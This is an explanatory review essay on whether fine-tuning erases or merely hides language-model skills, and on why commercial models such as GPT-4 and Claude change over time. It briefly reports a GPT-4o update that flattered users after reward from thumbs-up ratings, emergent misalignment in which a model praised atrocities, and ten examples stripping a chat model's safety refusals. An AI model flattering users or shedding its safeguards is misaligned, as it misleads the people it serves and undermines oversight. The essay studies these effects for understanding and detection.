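Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small transformers for skills that had survived fine-tuning. They pre-trained a model to count how often the letter a, b or c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call such an addition to an old skill a "wrapper".

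If the model had rarely counted b's in pre-training, its accuracy at counting a's collapsed during fine-tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned it with a low learning rate and then removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal signals.

They then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had often counted b's in pre-training reached perfect accuracy within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model, pre-trained to count b's, learned to count a's only at the higher of two learning rates, and took 4,500 steps. The retrained models therefore needed between 33% and about 98% fewer steps than the comparison model. These results fall far short of showing that fine-tuning leaves every skill untouched. At the higher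 learning rate, the probe was also less reliable at detecting the old count in models that had rarely counted b's.

Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on small models that write children's stories, after training them to stop using plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 300 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 69% for the first model and 44% for the second. Almost all the percentages they report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories, so chance could explain much of this gap.

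### Spurious forgetting

A model that improves after retraining may be learning again instead of recovering what it knew. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They pre-trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of this stage's 62,500 steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

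To test what remained, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each one on questions about half of the original facts, and tested it on the other half. An invented person's birthday can't be worked out from anyone else's, so a model that had lost the other half would have scored close to zero. The retrained models scored nearly 100% if the copy came from the first 150 steps, and 96% if it came from the end. They conclude that the model had kept the facts but lost "task alignment", its ability to apply them to the question format. They call this spurious forgetting.

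They saw a similar loss and recovery in safety training. Ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of recovery, because the score counts only refusals of harmful requests. Ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse nearly everything, even if it had forgotten its earlier safety training.

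Palit and colleagues later found a case where forgetting partly reversed. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, each with its own list of possible hometowns and employers, and then on new people whose hometowns and employers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

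They explain the collapse with a simple model of memory, in which a vector, or "key", represents each question:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the part that all the questions share, such as the wording "The hometown of … is", and eᵢ is specific to one person. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so two such keys overlap by about α. Training on a new fact therefore also shifts the model's internal state for every old fact, in proportion to α. When all the new answers come from one list, these shifts add up and favour answers from that list for every question. For example, suppose Boston scores 5, the other old cities 2 and the new cities 1. If training adds 6 to every new city, they all score 7 and rank above Boston, but Boston still ranks first among the old cities.

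The partial recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. Because of this rescaling, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with its answers, and training reduces it. The slow decline occurs because small changes to individual facts keep accumulating.

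Questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" and "Is 17063 prime?" differ only in the number, so α should be high for them. A shared shift could then change the model's default answer from "Yes" to "No", as may have happened in GPT-4. Undoing the shift would restore the old default, but would not enable the model to tell which of the two numbers is prime.

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained model, OLMo 2 1B, on new facts and tested it on facts it could already recall. Recall of the old facts dropped. It recovered with further training when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. They then subtracted from each table of weights the single strongest direction of change since fine-tuning began. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect. The edit gave the model no examples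 to learn from, so relearning can't explain the result.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

Whether a skill survives also depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

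Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different kinds of movement in the weights. With the optimizer they used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight has moved about ηt after t steps. If the direction varies at random, it has moved only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

- D/η for steady movement, and
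- D²/η² for random movement.

If the learning rate is three times lower, a steady change takes three times as many steps and a random drift takes nine times as many. In the experiments, which used three learning rates, the number of steps before the models stopped using the missing rules followed the pattern for steady change, while the number before they lost the ability to interpret those rules followed the pattern for random drift. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate should therefore leave a longer period in which a skill is unused but not yet lost.

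The same thing happened with ordinary text. An eight-layer model that had learned English and French was then trained only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers brought it back before that point, but relearned it much less well if they waited longer. In two small coding models from the Qwen2.5 family, Luo and colleagues found that output changed faster than the internal representation only in limited cases.

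Whether the ability is lost also depends on the model's spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) reports that models pre-trained close to the limit of what they can store cannot take in new information without overwriting old knowledge. The earlier explanation, that fine-tuning changes little and leaves the underlying skill intact, therefore seems to hold best when the fine-tuning is short and gentle and the model has capacity to spare.

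### Repairing a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning only made a model favour certain words, a fixed correction to its output should undo the damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested such a correction on 14 pairs of models, each an original and a version with further training. The correction divided every token's score by a constant and added a fixed bonus or penalty for common tokens. Yang measured how much of the lost accuracy in predicting web text the correction restored.

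The bonuses and penalties alone restored less than 10% of the loss in every pair, and the full correction restored at most 36%. Two models with extra training on mathematics had lost the most and recovered only about 1%. Most of the loss therefore did not come from a constant preference for certain words, though it could still come from a preference that changes with the prompt. Yang also damaged a simulated model at random, and the full correction restored 29% of that loss, so a partial recovery like this does not show that fine-tuning had merely hidden the skill.

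A more flexible repair achieves more. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached a small extra network to fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights and left the fine-tuned weights unchanged. In the main test, the six repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks, including one mathematics test. The researchers developed the method with labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have added some skill as well as uncovering existing skill. But the extra network is only about 0.13% the size of the main one, so it probably relies heavily on abilities that the fine-tuned model still has.

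### Role-play and what a model represents as true

A model can write a false statement while its internal signals still mark the statement as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected claims that are now considered false but that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They had Llama 3.3 70B play the characters using several methods, including prompting and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers.

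To see what the model represented as true, the researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had the model assert each claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

For comparison, they trained a model to show emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, and tested it on other false statements, many of them harmful. They also tried Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview.

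| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model speak like the characters but hardly changed what it represented as true. In a shorter account on the forum LessWrong, Sturgeon and colleagues quote the model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin withdrawing its claim about the aether and saying that it is no physicist. The model defended 64.9% of the claims that were true both in the character's time and today, so it did not simply give in to every challenge.

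Emergent misalignment changed the internal signals more. The figure of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise people who committed them. Scores for neutral statements and ordinary facts changed little, so there was no sign that even this training changed what the model represented as true in general.

The probes may measure how plausible or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. A claim's probe score also correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim.

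A friendly model might similarly write a wrong sum while representing the right one, as Joshi and colleagues' small transformers did. But Sturgeon and colleagues used well-known facts, and a model that answers immediately may never have computed whether 17077 is prime, in which case a probe would have no correct answer to find.

### Relearning multiplication and division

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a model relearns exact arithmetic. They trained a small model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained a second model the same way, but with English text in place of the multiplication and division. Then they trained the first model to copy the second one's outputs until the two responded almost identically, even to multiplication and division problems.

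A user could not have told from the two models' answers which one had once known how to multiply. But when Lee and colleagues trained both on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, the model that had once known how to multiply learned much faster at every learning rate they tried. They also trained a blank network to copy the other model, and this copy learned multiplication and division about as slowly as that model did. The faster model's advantage must therefore have come from something left in its weights.

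It is less clear how much of the ability was left. The first model might have kept a complete method for multiplying or only parts of one, and either could have made it learn faster. Retraining on half of the material and testing on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did, doesn't settle this for arithmetic, because practice on some multiplications also teaches a model to do others. Restoring the skill with a new prompt, or with an edit like the one Palit and colleagues made, would be better evidence that it was intact, because neither gives the model practice.

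Lee and colleagues also suppressed multiplication on purpose, whereas fine-tuning for warmth or brevity would reduce it by accident. In Sheikh's experiment, which is closer to the accidental case, two copies of a model stopped reasoning after training on everyday instructions. When Sheikh supplied the marker that opens the reasoning, one copy recovered almost fully, so it had kept nearly all of its skill but had not been using it. The other recovered only partly. It may have lost some of the skill, or it may have needed a different prompt.

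## Whether fine-tuning was the cause at all

Researchers who fine-tune a model know that its weights have changed, but people who use a commercial model see only its answers. Those answers depend not only on the weights but also on the hardware and software that run the model, the instructions the company adds to each request, and which of the company's models receives it. GPT-4's answers about primes might therefore have changed in 2023 for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

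### Other ways to change a model's answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on monitoring commercial models, lists many possible causes. Besides fine-tuning a model, a company can rewrite its system prompt or replace the model with a smaller one trained to copy it. The company can also save money by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization). Different chips and compilers can give slightly different results, and a routing error can send requests to badly configured servers.

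Small numerical differences matter when two answers are almost equally likely. A model gives every token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose that, when asked whether 17077 is prime, it scores "Yes" at 20.05 and "No" at 20.00, which gives "Yes" a probability of about 51%. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values in this range are 0.125 apart, so both scores round to 20.00. The software's rule for breaking ties then determines which answer the model gives.

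Random rounding errors would push some answers towards "prime" and others towards "composite", but GPT-4 switched to "composite" on almost all of the numbers. Quantization is harder to rule out because it changes the weights in a fixed way, so it could shift the answers to many similar questions in the same direction.

A stronger alternative to the fine-tuning explanation is that OpenAI added a hidden instruction to answer briefly. The March snapshot scored 24.4 points lower on the mixed set of primes and composites when the prompt did not ask for steps, so adding such an instruction to the March model could have caused about three-quarters of the fall between March and June without any training.

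Routing could have a similar effect, because two people can ask the same question and get answers from different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons at length. Goldman (2025) reported on the angry response in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

### The rumour that OpenAI had cut costs

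In July 2023, Barr reported in the Business Insider article *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber'* that GPT-4 had become faster while users complained of weaker logic and more errors. Sharon Zhou, head of the AI company Lamini, thought OpenAI was replacing the large model with a group of smaller, cheaper ones. She called this a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each input.

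Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Barr that OpenAI seemed to be giving up some quality to reduce costs, but he described the evidence as anecdotal. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's questions. The theory would explain why GPT-4 became faster and less accurate. But GPT-4 may have had this design since its launch, in which case the design can't explain a later decline.

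Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied on July 13 that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and wrote that each new version was smarter than the last. He suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed, according to VentureBeat's *No, OpenAI did not make GPT-4 dumber, says product leader*. The programmer Simon Willison took a similar view in *20th July 2023*, but complained that OpenAI changed its models without publishing release notes.

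Welinder's suggestion is a plausible explanation for the complaints. If a model gets 2% of questions wrong, someone who asks 10 questions has an 18% chance of seeing an error, and someone who asks 200 has a 98% chance. So the model can seem to get worse as people use it more, even though its error rate is constant. But heavier use can't explain the results on primes, because Chen and colleagues gave both snapshots the same questions and counted the answers. Welinder's denial was also too general to settle the matter, since he didn't mention tradeoffs, and a version can be better overall but worse at one task.

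### What the dated snapshots rule out

Many of the complaints concerned ChatGPT, whose settings OpenAI often adjusted. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* noted that users often described a difference between ChatGPT and the API, which programs use to send requests to a model. According to *Has OpenAI nerfed GPT-4*, a June 2023 blog post, an OpenAI employee claimed that the API models had not changed since March.

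Chen and colleagues compared dated snapshots, so changes to the ChatGPT website or in what users ask would not affect the comparison. A temporary fault is also unlikely, because Narayanan and Kapoor queried the same snapshots after the first version of the study appeared and found that the two snapshots still had opposite default answers. A fault would have had to last for weeks and affect each snapshot differently.

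But the June snapshot's date does not show what OpenAI changed. OpenAI could have given it new fine-tuning, fewer bits per weight, a smaller network or a hidden instruction, and any of these would have applied to every query. Fine-tuning is the most likely, because developers routinely use it to make new versions. OpenAI has confirmed that each of its later major updates to GPT-4o involved new training of this kind, but this is only circumstantial evidence about GPT-4 in 2023. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, OpenAI would have to run the March and June weights on the same servers, with the same precision and instructions, and publish the results.

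### Changes that Anthropic traced to its software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a decline in its Claude models that did not involve training. In August and early September 2025, three faults affected some of the company's servers:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a change in how Anthropic balanced traffic.
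- A wrong setting sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable token.

The model computed probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers later fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, they exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens.

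A software fault like this one, which sometimes dropped the most likely token, could make a model wrong about a prime without changing its weights. If a model gave "Yes" a 55% probability and "No" 45% when asked whether 17077 is prime, it would answer "No" whenever the fault dropped "Yes". But the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a steady change in answers across hundreds of primes would need a more consistent cause.

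The routing error was also too small to produce a change like GPT-4's across all users. If 16% of requests had gone to the wrong servers and all those answers had been wrong, a score of 97.6% would have fallen to about 82%. A single tester could have seen a larger drop, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

Anthropic began its investigation after complaints increased in late August. Its regular tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers reproduced the compiler bug in a small program and reversed the changes that had caused problems. The company reported no arithmetic scores, so it is unknown whether Claude got worse at arithmetic.

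A decline in Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, came even closer to the hidden-instruction theory. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, explained that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and that a bug had repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions. The company had also added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

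Engineers found the effect of that line by removing parts of the prompt one at a time and rerunning their tests. On one test, the line had lowered the scores of two models by 3%. Earlier tests over several weeks had shown no loss. Anthropic described the harm to coding and gave no results for arithmetic. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested only the API would not have seen the drop.

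### Changes that OpenAI traced to training

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked useful alone. One of them rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

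OpenAI noticed the flattery from early use within two days of completing the release. It first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous model. The rollback was good evidence that the update had caused the flattery, but it could not show which part was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

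OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, and the company wrote that they "generally looked good". It published no scores, so a small loss in arithmetic is possible. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a side effect. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Staff then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

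To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI had applied this reward only with prompts for the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without those prompts, by nearly the same proportion.

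OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the model learned to use the words because they earned rewards, and some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to use the words more. The company found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

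This is strong evidence that training for a tone can change behaviour outside the situations where developers reward that tone. But OpenAI did not mention arithmetic, and mentioning goblins often doesn't imply making mistakes about primes. The investigation also relied on reward scores and training examples that only OpenAI can see, so nobody else could carry out a similar check for the June 2023 GPT-4.

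### Changes in the wording or marking of a test

A score can also change because of how the test is marked. Nils Durner, a harsh critic of Chen and colleagues' study, wrote in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber* that one of the declines it reported came from a faulty marking script combined with a change in GPT-4's behaviour. When Simon Boehm repaired the script, it showed an improvement in GPT-4's score instead. The same problem is unlikely to explain the results on primes, because a one-word "Yes" or "No" is easy to mark.

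The wording of the questions can matter more. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and used a language model to reword them. Some versions added a polite request or a story about a farmer, and others changed the layout. A second model rejected versions that changed the answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem.

They then tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion weights at temperature 0, and asked for written working. The table gives GSM8K results for five of them. The "worst" score counts a problem only if the model solved the original and every rewording, while the "best" score counts it if the model solved at least one version.

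| Model | Worst | Original wording | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% |

Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between worst and best averaged 74.7 points. The typical effect of a single change of wording could be much smaller, because a model that independently solved each of 20 versions of a problem 95% of the time would solve all 20 for only 36% of problems. Qwen3-8B also scored only 48% on the original wording, far below the 83% that Shi and colleagues measured, so something about the set-up may have held it back.

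The effects of single types of rewording are more informative. Adding blank space made the models fail 11.7% of the problems they had previously got right, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made them fail 48.9%. When problems were rewritten like computer programs, the models failed 41.2% of those they had got right but solved 21.6% of those they had got wrong. At those rates, a model that originally got 80% right would fall to about 51%, while one that got 30% right would rise to about 33%. Strong models lose more partly because they start with more right answers.

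Models also lost 18.5% of the correct answers they had been most confident in. Thakur and colleagues got similar results when they used other models to write, check and mark the versions, but did not compare those models' judgments with people's, so some rewordings may have changed a problem more than intended.

Chen and colleagues used the same wording for both snapshots, so rewording did not cause the fall in accuracy on primes. The choice of wording could still have affected the size of the fall, since the prompt may have suited the June snapshot less than the March one. Ordinary users rarely ask a question twice in the same words, so a model that hasn't changed can seem to get better or worse from day to day.

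### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to ask it the same questions at intervals and compare the scores. But *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) points out that large benchmarks are expensive to repeat and that their questions may be in a model's training data. The paper proposes comparing the style of the model's text instead, using features such as word choice and emotional tone.

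For each feature, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F₁(x) be the share of texts in the first sample whose value for the feature is at most x, and F₂(x) the same share in the second sample. The test measures the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If every answer in one sample had fewer than 10 characters and every answer in the other had more than 100, D would be 1 for answer length. Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, an unchanged model would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Dima and colleagues therefore make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Their method could distinguish five OpenAI models from one another, though those models differed more than two versions of one model might.

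Some services also return token probabilities, which can shift before any answer changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks that compared each group of 24 measurements with the next. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in models with public weights. Published weights don't change by themselves, so many of these changes may have come from the way providers ran the models, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them said only that it made changes regularly.

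When a model's weights are public, outsiders can also compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy they run themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that does this, and it could detect a version of Gemma 2 with weights cut to 4 bits. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so independent researchers can't use this method to check the theory that the company reduced the model's precision.

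A failure to find a change means little unless the test could have detected one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October, tackles this by stating the smallest change a test can reliably find. Kaplan first tested each model twice without changing it, to measure the variation due to chance. For a test that should detect a real change 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest detectable change is

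2.8 × the standard error of the difference

The standard error measures how much the difference between two scores varies by chance. It shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With two runs of 1,000 primality questions and scores near 84%, the smallest change that can be detected reliably is about 4.6 points. GPT-4's score fell by 32.9 points, which is too much to attribute to chance, but the cause of the drop remains an open question.

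Kaplan measured dispositions, such as whether a model seeks more power than its task needs, but did not test arithmetic. The study used two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and deliberately changed their dispositions by fine-tuning them on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some or all of them harmful. The smallest detectable change on the self-interest questions ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Moving an unchanged model to a different server could shift its score by up to about 3 points.

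Qwen can answer with or without reasoning, so Kaplan repeated the test with a limited number of reasoning tokens. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 75% harmful training answers | 100% harmful training answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.9 | −39.8 |
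| 256 | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 | −4.4 | −16.9 |

Having the model reason for 256 tokens reduced the visible change by more than three-quarters when 75% of the answers in the training data were harmful, and by about half when all of them were. Reasoning made every version of the model give more acceptable answers, which left less room for the versions to differ, but Kaplan argues that this explains only part of the reduction. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

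A change in arithmetic might be hidden in the same way. If fine-tuning made a model more likely to answer "No" immediately to questions about primes, a test that let it work through the divisions first could miss the change. Outsiders would be more likely to find it if they asked each question both with and without letting the model reason first, and used enough numbers to detect a small difference in each case.

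## Whether the change can be predicted and prevented

Developers can test a model before and after they fine-tune it, so they can notice more easily than outsiders that its answers about primes have changed. Ideally, they would predict the change before fine-tuning. People who call a side effect unpredictable may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that nobody foresaw it, that the same data affects models or training runs differently, or that no measurement could have forecast it.

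Some side effects have surprised developers, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. There is good evidence that the same data can affect two models very differently. Researchers have found several measures that track losses from fine-tuning, so there is less support for the claim that no measurement could help. They did not test these measures on questions about primes.

### Differences between models and training runs

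In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and solving Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. In one version of the training, every model learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The researchers then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, on competition mathematics, and on two safety tests.

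Training on instructions raised the instruction scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by about the same amount, 25.2 and 24.2 points. But Llama's average score on the other tasks fell by 27.8 points and Qwen's by only 5.6, even though a Llama model had written the training answers. After training on Countdown the losses were closer, at 36.4 points for Llama and 29.2 for Qwen. These averages mix mathematics with safety and other subjects, so they don't show how much arithmetic each model lost. Shi and colleagues also found that the same conversations had different effects on different model families.

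Two training runs on the same model and data can also give different results. Each run uses a random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A default answer could be especially sensitive to the seed if fine-tuning left the average log-odds of "prime" near zero, because small differences between runs could then make the default either "prime" or "composite".

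Testing one copy on more questions does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each of R copies answers N fresh questions with an accuracy of about a. The standard error of their average is then roughly

√(s²/R + a(1 − a)/(RN))

If s is 5 points (an invented value) and a is 80%, one copy tested on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 5.2 points. Testing it on 10,000 questions lowers the error only to 5.0, but training four copies and testing each on 1,000 questions lowers it to 2.6. The tables in *Retaining by Doing* give one figure for each model and task, with no range across seeds, so part of the gap between Llama and Qwen could come from chance differences between runs.

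### Hidden factors in the training data

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, looked for patterns behind side effects like these. They trained nine low-rank corrections, or adapters, for the base model Llama 3.2 3B, each on 10,000 examples from one dataset. They tested the model with each adapter on ten test sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of them: GSM8K, bare sums from the Goat dataset, product reviews and film reviews. The model had to label film reviews as positive or negative, and product reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

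| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | Goat sums | Flipkart product reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.78 | 6.36 | 63.55 | 51.45 |
| MetaMath (word problems) | 44.96 | 5.40 | 46.10 | 49.65 |
| Goat (bare sums) | 13.42 | 24.65 | 57.85 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.18 | 8.45 | 70.90 | 51.15 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9.33 | 6.00 | 5.85 | 53.50 |
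| Flipkart (product reviews) | 14.59 | 5.96 | 92.65 | 77.15 |

To summarize the full set of results, Krishna and colleagues used principal component analysis. They first rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. The method then approximates the rescaled score of model i on test j by a sum over a few hidden factors:

zᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ vⱼₖ

Here vⱼₖ is how strongly test j depends on factor k, and wᵢₖ is the model's weight on that factor. Four factors accounted for about 75% of the variation. The researchers named each factor after the tests that depended on it most: reasoning, sentiment, general language understanding, and arithmetic with large numbers.

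Training on Flipkart reviews gave the model a high weight on sentiment and a negative weight on arithmetic. These weights are positions on the rescaled factors, not percentage points. The model's accuracy rose by 25.7 points on IMDB reviews and fell by only 0.4 points on Goat sums, a drop small enough that it could easily be chance. Its accuracy also rose by 4.8 points on GSM8K, so the negative weight does not show that the model got worse at arithmetic in general.

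The 75% figure is weak evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted. The analysis covered only 11 models and ten tests, and by a rough calculation, four factors would account for about 80% of the variation in a table of random numbers of that size. The factors also summarize scores the researchers already had. Forecasting the effects of a new dataset would be a much harder test.

Specific properties of the training data, such as answer length, were a better guide than general similarity between datasets. Training on programming raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, while training on bare sums raised it by 3.6. Krishna and colleagues link the difference to answer length, because the programming answers were long, like solutions to word problems, and the answers to the sums were short. MNLI closely resembled the MetaMath word problems in style and meaning, but training on it did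 not help with GSM8K. Training on Flipkart did help, although its style was very different.

The mix of answers in the training data also mattered. Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data from around 20% to 50%. The model trained on this version scored 57.80% on IMDB reviews instead of 77.15%, and it called more of them negative. Kapoor's conjecture about GPT-4 depends on a similar effect. The MNLI adapter seems to favor one answer even more strongly. It scored 5.85% on Flipkart reviews, close to the 4.9% it would get by always answering "neutral", which is also one of the three labels in MNLI.

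Some of the gains in arithmetic may have little to do with the content of the training. A smaller Llama model, with 1 billion weights, scored 14.11% on GSM8K without fine-tuning when the prompt contained three examples. The 3-billion model scored 9.78% without examples, which probably understates its ability. Training on reviews may simply have made it more likely to finish an answer. The results also depend on details of the set-up. The adapter trained on Amazon reviews scored 12.97% on GSM8K in the main experiment, but 3.34% when trained with correct labels in a separate experiment on mislabelled data.

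### Forecasting individual answers

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict which of a model's correct answers would become wrong after an update. They took three instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights, corrected one wrong answer at a time with a little extra training, and checked which answers had changed from right to wrong.

In one case, after researchers corrected a model's answer to an exam question about public relations, the model wrongly said that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. Before the correction, "duplicates" had scored −2.23 and "not" had scored −2.30, a lead of only 0.07. The correction lowered both scores, but it lowered "duplicates" slightly more, which put "not" ahead by 0.07.

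The exam question had nothing to do with duplicates, but training on it had lowered the scores of both words there by more than 3. This did no harm on the exam question, where neither word was a likely answer. Between 8% and 11% of the change carried over to the question about losing weight, which was enough to reverse a near tie. For a small update, the relation is

change in scores on the old question ≈ Θ(old, new) Θ(new, new)⁻¹ × change in scores on the new question

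The table Θ contains inner products of gradients, the same quantities that determine whether one training step disturbs another task. Computing it for a whole model takes a great deal of computation, so Jin and Ren trained a small forecaster to estimate how much of the change would carry over. It worked fairly well for BART models but failed for T5 models. A second forecaster compared learned summaries of the two questions and also used how often earlier updates had made each answer wrong. It gave better forecasts across several set-ups but less insight into why an answer would change.

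When the training included the old questions that the forecaster rated most at risk, Jin and Ren's models forgot less than when it included old questions chosen at random. But the forecaster must be trained on a record of earlier updates and the damage they caused. Fine-tuning for friendliness also involves thousands of examples, a much larger change than one correction.

As a precaution, a developer can measure how close the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" are before fine-tuning, when it is asked whether each of a set of numbers is prime. If the two are nearly tied for most numbers, almost any fine-tuning could reverse the model's default answer.

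### Divergence from the original model

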